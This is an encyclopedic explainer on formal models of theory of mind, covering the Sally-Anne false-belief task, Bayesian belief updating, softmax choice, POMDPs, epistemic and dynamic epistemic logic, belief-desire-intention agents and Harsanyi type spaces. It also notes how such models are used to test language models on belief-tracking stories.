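# Probabilistic models of what agents believe about each other, and how they compare with language models

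## Beliefs, goals and beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict what an agent does by attributing beliefs, goals and perceptions to it. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children. Logicians, economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of agents that reason about other agents, and more recently researchers have given the psychologists' tests to language models.

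### The false-belief task

The best-known of those tests uses a short story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

She will look in the basket, but young children tend to answer "the box". Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first version of the task in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it for autistic children, and this simpler version became the standard one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers think infants already understand false beliefs, but most of the field doubts it. The evidence for apes is weaker still.

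Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a child who ignored minds and named the marble's location would also get the right answer. Leslie (2000) adds that the prediction also depends on Sally wanting the marble.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. A child who knows what a belief is might still fail at any of these. Debbie Zaitchik's 1990 "false photograph" story, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes, controls for these demands. Sally photographs the object in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child says where it will be in the picture. The story is about as hard to follow, but the outdated record is a photograph instead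 of a belief.

A model of the task must already distinguish the state of the world (the marble is in the box) from Sally's belief (it is in the basket). The question "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" adds Anne's belief about Sally's belief. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) uses this extension to illustrate nested belief. In the plain story the answer is again the basket, so a respondent could answer correctly without considering Anne's view. Suppose instead that Sally watched the marble being moved through a window and Anne did not notice. The marble is in the box and Sally believes it is there, but Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Epistemic logic represents such a situation with possible worlds, while the probabilistic models start from numerical probabilities.

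### Belief as a probability distribution

In these models a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Sally's belief b assigns one probability to "basket" and another to "box", and the two sum to 1. Storing only the most likely state is not enough in general. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain that an agent that is lost should perhaps stop and read a map, and it can only decide to do so if it keeps track of how uncertain it is.

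Bayes' rule gives the new belief after an observation o:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / Σ P(o | s′) × P(s′)

The prior P(s) is the agent's belief before the observation, and the likelihood P(o | s) is the chance of the observation if s is the true state. Dividing by the sum over all states s′ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Sally knows that Anne plays tricks, and returns thinking there is a 0.9 probability that the marble is in the basket and a 0.1 probability that it is in the box. She notices that the lid of the box is ajar. She thinks the lid would be ajar 60% of the time if the marble were in the box, and 10% of the time otherwise. Multiplying her initial probabilities by these figures gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the box and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the basket. Dividing each by their sum, 0.15, gives 0.4 for the box and 0.6 for the basket, so Sally still thinks the basket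 is more likely, but is much less sure.

An observer who saw the whole episode puts probability 1 on the box and can still work out that Sally's probability is 0.4. If Anne does not know whether Sally noticed the lid, she might think it equally likely that Sally's probability for the box is 0.1 or 0.4. Anne's belief is then a distribution over Sally's possible distributions. Replacing it with the average, 0.25, would lose information Anne needs, because Sally's probability is not 0.25 in either case.

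### Goals as utilities, and imperfect choice

A goal enters as a utility function U(s, a), a number for how good it is for the agent to take action a when the state is s. The expected utility of an action weights those numbers by the agent's belief:

EU(a) = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)

If finding the marble at the first attempt is worth 1 to Sally and an empty container is worth 0, then after the update the basket has an expected utility of 0.6 and the box 0.4. A perfect maximiser therefore always goes to the basket. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn from Sally's actions, because a model that assigns zero probability to her opening the box cannot explain it if she does.

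Most models in this field therefore assume softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. With only two actions, the formula reduces to a logistic function of β times the difference in expected utility. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this form to people comparing two outputs of a language model. For Sally, the difference in expected utility is 0.2. At β = 0 she chooses at random, at β = 1 she goes to the basket 55% of the time, and at β = 10 she goes there 88% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better option approaches 100%.

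The value of β can be interpreted only relative to a unit of utility. If the marble is worth 10 instead of 1, β = 1 also gives 88%. Pitis (2026) states in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. So an observer who only sees Sally choose the basket 88% of the time cannot tell whether she wants the marble badly or chooses carefully. Some work fixes the unit by convention. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measures utility in a fixed number of tokens across all its games.

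Pitis derives this exponential formula from axioms, for choices among at least three actions. The central axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives: how much more likely the agent is to choose one action than another depends only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. Together with the requirement that better actions get higher probability, this axiom implies the exponential form. Further axioms determine the value of having the choice. Pitis offers the axioms as constraints on how an artificial agent should choose, so the theorem is not evidence that people choose this way.

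Independence is also known to fail when options resemble each other. In Pitis's example, ten of eleven equally good responses are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten a combined probability of about 91%, although the eleven responses have only two distinct meanings. The same problem arises in modelling Sally. If the basket and the box are equally attractive, each gets a probability of one half. But if the modeller lists "open the box with the left hand" and "open the box with the right hand" as separate actions, the box's share rises to two thirds.

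### Acting over time: the POMDP

Sally makes one choice and the story ends. For an agent that acts repeatedly and sees the world only through noisy observations, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its parts are:

- a set of states S, one of which is the true state at any moment;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
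- a set of observations Ω, with a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which plays the part of utility at each step.

The agent never sees the state. It carries a belief b and revises it after each action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / P(o | a, b)

This is Bayes' rule applied after a prediction step. The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O multiplies it by how likely the agent's observation is in that state, and the denominator again makes the probabilities sum to 1.

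Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west, and a wall at either end leaves it where it was. Before it looks, its probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then sees that it is not at the goal, so the third probability drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, it assigns probability 0.736 to square 4. A correctly computed belief summarises the entire history, so remembering the individual moves would add nothing.

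The other example, the tiger problem, adds rewards. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so the agent should listen. If it has one action left and believes a door is safe with probability p, opening that door is better than listening only when 10p − 100(1 − p) > −1, which means p must be above 0.9. One growl from behind the other door raises p from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. The best long-run plan is to keep listening until one side is two growls ahead. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises to five.

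A POMDP does not represent other agents as agents. If someone else is also opening doors, the modeller has to treat that person's actions as noise in the transition function. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) identifies two drawbacks. Growls become less informative because the tiger may have moved between them, and the agent cannot learn about the other person from repeated encounters. A POMDP can, however, serve as an observer's model of somebody else. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses one to infer a person's beliefs and desires from the path the person walks, a method known as inverse planning.

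### Order and level

The depth of such reasoning can be described by the order of a belief or the level of an agent. A belief's order is the number of nested believers. An agent's level is the number of layers of modelling it performs. A level-0 agent does not model others as reasoners, and a level-l agent models others as agents of level l − 1 or lower.

| Belief | Order | Lowest level at which an agent can hold it |
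|---|---|---|
| Sally believes the marble is in the basket | 1 | 0 |
| Anne believes Sally believes it is in the basket | 2 | 1 |
| Sally believes Anne believes Sally believes it is in the basket | 3 | 2 |

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's construction, a level-l agent can hold beliefs up to order l + 1, because even a level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical world. Level-0 beliefs are distributions over physical states, and level-1 beliefs are joint distributions over physical states and level-0 models of the other agent. An agent's beliefs may not reach the maximum order for its level. For example, a level-1 agent may model the other agent as picking every action with equal probability, which attributes no beliefs to it.

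Published work uses "order" and "level" inconsistently. In Hi-ToM, a widely used set of test stories, the order is the number of believers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) explains that Hi-ToM's zeroth-order question is where the object is, and its first-order question is where one agent thinks it is. *EnactToM* (2026) calls one agent's knowledge of a fact "zeroth-order", so its numbers are one lower than Hi-ToM's. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses "order" to mean level, and its order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment.

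Counting the believers in a question can also overstate how much reasoning it takes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw the cake moved for the last time, and knew that the others were watching, that one event settles the answer. The paper defines a question's "effective order" as the number of distinct events needed to settle its successive layers (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on). Of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, only 3 have an effective order of four. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning, whoever answers them.

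### Language models, and two questions

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. Training adjusts its billions of parameters until it predicts a huge body of text well, and further training on instructions and human ratings shapes how it responds to users. In a POMDP, a designer writes down the states, transitions and rewards that determine the agent's behaviour, but nobody writes a variable for Sally's belief into a language model. The model has learned whatever it does with her story, possibly from text that included the story itself. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that researchers fail to predict many such abilities from the training objective, the data and the architecture, and have to discover them by experiment.

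Any comparison between explicit models and language models raises two questions. The first is what an agent must represent to deal well with others. Sally's story calls for a belief and a desire, but it is far from clear how many further orders of belief are worth representing, or when graded probabilities matter. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps of embedding already make people uncomfortable.

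The second is whether the agent must represent these things explicitly. Wimmer and Perner write in their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, that understanding another person's wrong belief requires explicitly representing that the belief is wrong. Baker and colleagues contrast "model-based" accounts, in which the observer uses a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer the mental states behind an action, with "cue-based" accounts, in which the observer judges directly from learned associations with what they see. Another view, simulation, does without a separate theory of other minds. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes a person predicting others by running their own reasoning on the other's supposed beliefs and desires.

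Behaviour alone is often not enough to decide between such accounts. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a person struggling to reach bananas, and she picked the photograph of the solution in 21 of 24 trials. They believed she had understood what the person wanted, but conceded that the result could not rule out familiarity with similar sequences of events. They proposed further experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

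## Logics of knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic represents knowledge and belief without numbers. An agent either knows a fact or does not, and the same is true of anyone reasoning about that agent. Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of the subject in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) introduced the interpretation most logicians still use, in which an agent knows p if p is true in every world the agent considers possible.

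### Possible worlds

A possible world is one way things might be. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news from London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world this person considers possible, but raining in London in only some of them. So the person knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London. A reliable report from London would rule out some of these worlds, and the person knows more as fewer remain.

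A Kripke model makes this exact. It has a set of worlds, a list of the facts that are true at each, and a relation Rᵢ for each agent i, which logicians draw as arrows. An arrow from w to v means that in world w the agent considers v possible. Then:

Kᵢp is true at w if and only if p is true at every v with w Rᵢ v.

Kᵢp ("agent i knows p") is true or false at each world, just as p is, so it can replace p in the definition of knowledge. For example, K₁K₂p means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows p. The same definition covers all higher orders of knowledge.

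Possible-worlds models of what agents know about each other need to include worlds that an agent knows are false. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, two players each hold one card from a deck of A, B and C, and the third card lies face down. Suppose player 1 has A and player 2 has B. Player 1 can see her A, so she knows that the deal in which she has B and player 2 has C is false. The model still has to include that deal, because as far as she knows, player 2 might have C, and if he did, he would consider that deal possible.

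Two worlds can agree on every fact about the cards and differ only in what somebody knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), no fixed finite number of worlds can represent every higher-order state of information.

### Knowledge and belief

Each pattern of arrows corresponds to a principle about knowledge or belief. These five matter most:

| Axiom | In words | Pattern of arrows |
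|---|---|---|
| K | An agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q | Any |
| T | What an agent knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | An agent never believes a contradiction | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | An agent that knows p knows that it knows p | If w leads to v and v to u, then w leads to u |
| 5 | An agent that does not know p knows that it does not | If w leads to both v and u, then v leads to u |

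The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has all five axioms (D follows from T), and the usual logic of belief, KD45, has all but T. In S5 the worlds fall into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. Economists, following Robert Aumann, usually work with these groups directly, and Fagin and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent.

Modeling Sally's story requires the logic of belief, because her belief is false. The marble is in the box, but her only arrow from that world leads to one where the marble is in the basket. Axiom T would add an arrow from the box world to itself, and she would then no longer believe the marble was in the basket. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) uses KD45 models for this reason.

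Not everyone accepts S5 even for knowledge. Hintikka rejected axiom 5, and Sally's false belief is one reason to doubt it. She does not know that the marble is in the basket, because it isn't, but she does not know that she doesn't know. The axiom also causes a problem in models that include both knowledge and belief. Suppose that people believe whatever they know, and that when they believe something they also believe they know it. Sally believes the marble is in the basket, so she believes she knows it. If she did not know it, then by axiom 5 she would know that she did not, and so she would believe that she did not. She would then hold contradictory beliefs, which axiom D forbids. So she must know it, and the same argument makes every belief knowledge. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann pointed this out in 1986, and a modeller has to give up one of the assumptions to avoid it.

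### Common knowledge and the muddy children

A fact p is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Ep means "everyone knows p", E²p means "everyone knows that everyone knows p", and so on, while Cp means "p is common knowledge". Eᵏp is true at a world if p is true at every world you can reach from it by following k arrows, whichever agents the arrows belong to. Cp is true at a world if p is true at every world you can reach from it by following any number of arrows.

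The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea of common knowledge in 1969 to explain conventions. A driver who knows that red means "stop" is safe at a junction only if the other drivers know it too, and know that everyone else does.

The muddy children puzzle shows how much the higher orders can matter. Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and Charlie does not. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead," and then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time.

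Write each world as three digits for Alice, Bob and Charlie, with 1 for muddy. The actual world is 110.

| Moment | Worlds left in the model | Alice considers | Bob considers | Charlie considers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | All eight | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After he speaks | All except 000 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After all three answer "no" | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
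| After Alice and Bob answer "yes" | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Every child could already see some mud, so the father's announcement leaves the last three columns unchanged, but it does change what Alice thinks Bob might be thinking. She considers 010 possible, and in that world Bob sees two clean foreheads and considers 000 possible. So before the announcement Ep was true and E²p was false. The announcement removes 000, so Alice now knows that if she were clean, Bob would realise at once that he was the muddy one. When he answers "no", she can rule out 010. Bob reasons in the same way about her. Charlie has to wait until Alice and Bob say "yes" in the second round, which they couldn't do if all three were muddy.

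If the father had asked his question without making the announcement, the children would have kept answering "no" forever. Every child is unsure in all eight worlds, so a "no" carries no information.

The children need only part of the infinite series. Fagin and colleagues note that k muddy children can solve the puzzle if Eᵏp is true, but not if only Eᵏ⁻¹p is. Two muddy children need second-order knowledge, and ten need tenth-order. The children also need to know, to nearly the same depth, that the others can see, reason and tell the truth.

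The announcement has to be public. If the father whispered the same words to each child separately, they would learn nothing. Even if each child had secretly hidden microphones on the others, so that they all knew that they had all heard, they would lack common knowledge, because none of them would know about the others' microphones. A public announcement produces every level of this knowledge at once, by putting the children in a situation where they all know that p is true and that they are all in that situation. Fagin and colleagues show that a group whose members cannot receive a message simultaneously cannot strictly attain common knowledge, and they propose weaker substitutes.

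A more informative announcement can be less useful. If the father says "Alice is muddy", Alice will answer "yes" whether or not Bob's forehead is muddy, so Bob will never find out if it is.

### Events that some agents miss

Removing worlds works for public announcements, but Sally's story depends on an event she does not see. Dynamic epistemic logic handles unseen events by modelling them the way it models agents' beliefs. An event model contains several possible events, with arrows showing which events each agent thinks may be happening. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for it to happen, and a postcondition, which the event makes true.

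The update pairs every world with every event whose precondition holds there. Each pair is a new world, with its facts changed according to the event's postcondition. An agent's arrow leads from one pair to another only if the agent has an arrow between the two old worlds and another between the two events.

Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, runs the Sally and Anne story through this procedure:

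1. Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves. Everyone agrees about this, so there is one world, where the marble is in the basket.
2. Anne moves the marble. The event model has two events, "the marble moves" and "nothing happens". The first is what actually happens, and Anne knows it. Sally's arrow leads from the first to the second.
3. The update gives two worlds, one with the marble in the box and one with it in the basket. The box world is actual. Anne's arrow there leads back to the same world, and Sally's leads to the basket world.
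4. Sally returns, which changes her whereabouts in both worlds but none of the arrows.

In the final model, Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Anne believes it is in the box, and she believes that Sally believes it is in the basket.

Bolander then objects that the modeller has written into step 2 that Sally misses the move. If she stays in the room and the modeller uses the same event, she still ends up with a false belief about something that happened in front of her. He fixes this by making the arrows conditional. He adds facts of the form "Sally sees Anne" to the worlds, and Sally's arrow leads to "nothing happens" only where she does not see Anne. One general-purpose action then covers both versions of the story. It needs two events, whereas the standard method would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n agents, or 513 for ten.

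The repaired version also handles the story in which Sally secretly watches through the window. In Bolander's example, which has the same structure, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, then peeks through the window while Mary, who has not noticed him, moves it to a box. The final model has three relevant worlds. In the actual world, John knows that the chocolate is in the box. Mary's arrow leads from there to a world where John is not watching, and John's arrow leads from that world to one where the chocolate is still in the drawer. So Mary believes that John believes it is in the drawer. The model also covers third-order questions, such as where John thinks Mary thinks he thinks the chocolate is, with no extra work.

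Bolander's model does not handle what happens when Sally opens the basket. Her only arrow leads to a world where the marble is inside, and seeing the empty basket removes that world. She is left with no arrows, so by the definition of belief she believes everything, including contradictions. Bolander says that revising false beliefs and handling lies would require a model in which agents rank worlds by plausibility. Bayes' rule has a similar gap if Sally gave the box a probability of exactly zero, because updating would require dividing by zero. If she had given the box even a small probability, she could correct her belief.

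### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An observer uses the models above to work out what Sally believes. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the mental states direct the agent's own actions. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires. Sally may want both to play with her marble and to stay in the garden. Once she intends to fetch the marble, she stops weighing the two, works out how to get it, and rejects plans that would interfere. Bratman thought agents need intentions because they don't have time to reconsider everything at every moment.

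Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this account into a logic in 1991. They gave each agent three sets of arrows, for beliefs, desires and intentions, and made each world a branching tree of possible futures. Programs built on this design repeatedly update their beliefs, consider their options, commit to some as intentions, and carry out the next step of a plan.

Rao and Georgeff also described three degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" one also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an "open-minded" one gives up if it no longer has the goal. If Sally is single-minded and finds the basket empty, she will look elsewhere.

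A BDI agent does not automatically have a theory of mind, since its beliefs might be entirely about marbles and boxes.

Separate arrows for intention allow Sally to intend to cross the room, and believe that this will make the floor creak, without intending the creak. But an agent must still intend everything that follows by logic alone from what it intends. This is a version of a more general difficulty with possible worlds.

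### Logical omniscience

The difficulty is that these agents are perfect logicians. As an objection to epistemic logic, it goes like this:

1. An agent knows p if and only if p is true in every world it considers possible.
2. The laws of logic hold in every possible world, so if q follows from p, then q is true wherever p is.
3. Therefore an agent that knows p knows everything that follows from p.
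4. Real agents do not. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, although the rules settle the answer.
5. Therefore the logic does not describe what real agents know.

Choosing different axioms from the table does not help. Step 3 holds however the modeller draws the arrows.

One reply accepts step 3 but takes Kp to mean that p follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Hintikka's early reply was along these lines, and Fagin and colleagues similarly describe knowledge as something a system's designer ascribes to it from outside. This reading is reasonable for analysing a computer network but less satisfactory for predicting behaviour, because agents act on what they have worked out. In the muddy children puzzle, Alice learns from Bob's "no" only because she assumes that he would have drawn the right conclusion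 from two clean foreheads. If he would have failed to draw it, she will decide she is muddy when she may not be.

Hintikka later denied step 2. He allowed "impossible" worlds, which contain hidden contradictions. An agent who fails to notice the contradictions may treat such a world as possible. However, without some restriction on these worlds, no principles of knowledge hold. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both of Hintikka's responses fail.

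A third approach separates implicit from explicit knowledge. An agent explicitly knows p only if p follows from its information and the agent is aware of p. An agent can be aware of p without being aware of all its consequences, so it need not explicitly know everything that follows from what it explicitly knows. However, the modeller has to specify what each agent is aware of, and the logic does not determine this.

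The objection is more serious for some purposes than for others. Bolander wants a reasoning system for artificial agents and says he is not modelling how people solve false-belief tasks. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* does aim to model people, and it proposes a different framework because of doubts that epistemic logic fits their higher-order thinking. Moving to probabilities would not remove the problem, because if q follows from p, the laws of probability require an agent to consider q at least as likely as p, however hard the proof is to find.

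### Adding probabilities to possible worlds

Probabilities do fix another shortcoming of Kripke models, which don't represent how likely an agent thinks each possibility is. When Sally noticed that the lid of the box was ajar, her probability for the box rose from 0.1 to 0.4. A Kripke model stays the same, because she considered both places possible before and still does. It therefore can't explain why she might now check the box first if, say, it were much closer, or determine when the agent in the tiger problem should stop listening and open a door.

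Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, combined the two approaches. They kept the worlds and arrows, and gave each agent a probability distribution at each world. Perry, in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, summarises the main definition:

wᵢ(p) ≥ b is true at world s if and only if the worlds where p is true have a total probability of at least b, according to agent i's distribution at s.

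A statement about one agent's probabilities is true or false at each world, so other agents can assign probabilities to it. Anne does not know whether Sally noticed the lid, so she considers two worlds possible, each with probability 0.5. In one, Sally assigns the box a probability of 0.4, and in the other, 0.1. Anne therefore assigns probability 0.5 to the statement "Sally's probability for the box is at least 0.4".

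Fagin and Halpern usually require an agent's distribution to cover only worlds the agent considers possible, so anything the agent knows has probability 1. But an agent can give p probability 1 without knowing p, because it may still consider possible a world where p is false.

The framework can also leave some probabilities unspecified. Perry uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, and we aren't told how he chooses. The probability that the car is behind door 1 could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. If he chooses at random, it is 1/3. Switching is at least as good as staying in every case, so the contestant can decide without knowing how the host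 chooses.

Fagin and Halpern also define a graded version of common knowledge, in which, for example, everyone is at least 95% sure of p, everyone is at least 95% sure that p is true and that everyone is at least 95% sure of it, and so on. This is useful when messages sometimes get lost and full common knowledge can't be achieved. Game theorists represent the same kind of nested uncertainty with types, each of which specifies an agent's beliefs about the world and about the other agents' types.

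### Current uses

These logics are mostly used where somebody can list the relevant facts and events in advance, as in checking software. Logan (2026), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, considers a programmer who is 60% sure that one part of a program works and 60% sure about another. If the whole program depends on both, and she knows nothing about how the two are related, she can be only 20% sure that it works, because the lowest possible probability that both parts work is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

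Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, implemented the logic on a humanoid robot. Neural networks turn the robot's sensor data into descriptions of actions, and the robot uses the logic to track who believes what. It passed a range of false-belief tasks involving people and could, without being asked, offer someone information they were missing. Planning with these models is harder because, with unrestricted event models, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some sequence of actions will reach a given goal. Practical planners therefore restrict the kinds of action they allow.

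Some research on language models also uses the BDI vocabulary. *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), includes a study of belief-desire-intention dynamics in language models playing the p-beauty contest, a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess.

Researchers can also use dynamic epistemic logic to check a language model's answers about a story. Once the chocolate story is written as an initial state and four actions, a program can compute what John and Mary believe after each action. Comparing these results with the language model's answers at each step shows where the model first gave a wrong answer, which a single question at the end would not. The check depends on specifying the actions correctly, including who saw whom. Some hybrid methods use a language model to translate the English into logic.

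## Belief hierarchies and types

Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs every player knew. John Harsanyi thought nested beliefs were the reason. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, describes two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The price firm 1 should charge depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 2 will charge, and therefore on what firm 1 believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end.

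A firm's beliefs of every order form its belief hierarchy. With n firms, each has n − 1 first-order beliefs and (n − 1)² second-order beliefs.

### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi replaced the list of beliefs about beliefs with a lottery held before the game starts. The lottery determines each firm's costs and how much each firm finds out about the other. Each firm sees only its own part of the result, which is its type. Both firms know the probabilities of the lottery, so they are like card players who know the deck but not each other's hands. Game theorists already knew how to analyse card games.

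In modern notation, a model has a set of states Θ and a set of types for each agent. Each type has a probability distribution over the states and the other agents' types. The types are only labels, and the whole hierarchy of beliefs can be calculated from these distributions, so the definition is not circular even though a type is partly a belief about other agents' types.

Suppose the state is "high" or "low" with equal probability. Alice and Bob each get a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each has two types, one for each signal. If Alice's signal is "high", her type has this distribution:

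| | Bob's signal is "high" | Bob's signal is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The state is high | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The state is low | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The top row adds up to 0.8, which is her first-order belief in the high state. The left column adds up to 0.68, so she thinks it 68% likely that Bob also saw "high" and gives the high state a probability of 0.8. Otherwise he gives it 0.2. On average, she expects his probability for the high state to be 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

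Bob is in the same position. If he saw "high", he expects Alice's probability to be 0.608, and if he saw "low", he expects 0.392. So Alice expects him to expect 0.68 × 0.608 + 0.32 × 0.392 = 0.539.

These numbers approach 0.5, and each is 0.36 times as far from it as the one before. Suppose an agent who saw "high" has an expectation of 0.5 + d at some order. By symmetry, an agent who saw "low" has an expectation of 0.5 − d. At the next order, an agent who saw "high" expects 0.68 × (0.5 + d) + 0.32 × (0.5 − d), which is 0.5 + 0.36d. The first four distances from 0.5 are therefore 0.3, 0.108, 0.039 and 0.014, and by the sixth order the expectation is 0.502. Alice's signal is much weaker evidence about what Bob thinks she thinks he thinks than about the state. If signals were right 95% of the time, the factor would be 0.81 and the expectations would approach 0.5 more slowly.

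### Which hierarchies are types

Every type generates a hierarchy, but Harsanyi left open whether every reasonable hierarchy belongs to some type. Mertens and Zamir (1985) proved in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* that the hierarchies can be made into types. Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) gave a more elementary construction in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*. Oyama's (2015) lecture slides, also titled *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, go through that construction step by step.

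A first-order belief is a distribution over Θ. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over Θ and the other agent's first-order beliefs. It has to be joint because Alice thinks Bob's belief depends on the state. He has probably seen "high" if the state is high, and probably hasn't if it is low. A third-order belief adds the other agent's second-order beliefs, and so on.

The orders overlap, since Alice's second-order belief also contains a probability for the high state. A hierarchy is coherent if each order agrees with the one below it wherever they overlap. Alice's is coherent because the probabilities for the high state in her second-order belief, 0.64 and 0.16, add up to the 0.8 in her first-order belief. If they added up to 0.7, no single distribution could produce both totals, and it would be unclear which one she should bet on.

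Brandenburger and Dekel proved that a coherent hierarchy determines exactly one distribution over the states and the other agent's entire hierarchy. This makes a coherent hierarchy nearly a type, but Alice might be coherent and suspect that Bob is not, and an incoherent hierarchy would not determine any belief about hers. Alice must therefore also be certain that Bob is coherent, certain that he is certain that she is coherent, and so on. The hierarchies that meet these conditions form the universal type space. Each one corresponds to a distribution over the states and the other agent's hierarchies in the same space, so each one is a type. Any ordinary type space, including the one with two signals, has a counterpart inside the universal type space.

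Mertens and Zamir also proved that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. These constructions need assumptions about which states count as near each other. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1996) showed that a universal type space exists without these assumptions, although a coherent hierarchy may then fail to describe a type.

### The common prior

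Alice's and Bob's beliefs in the example differ only because they saw different signals. Before the signals arrived, both gave the high state a probability of 0.5. The assumption that agents start with the same probabilities is called the common prior assumption, and the definition of a type does not require it. Harsanyi used it for most of his theory but also extended the theory to agents without a common prior.

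The prior describes beliefs at an earlier time, or at no actual time if the lottery is only a device. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, shows how to detect it from people's current beliefs. For example, Eve could state the return she expects on IBM stock, Adam could state what he expects Eve's answer to be, Eve could state what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. A second series of answers starts with Adam. Samet proved that each series converges to a number that is common knowledge between them. They have a common prior if and only if the two series converge to the same number for every quantity. That number is then the quantity's expected value under the prior, which is why Alice's expectations approach 0.5.

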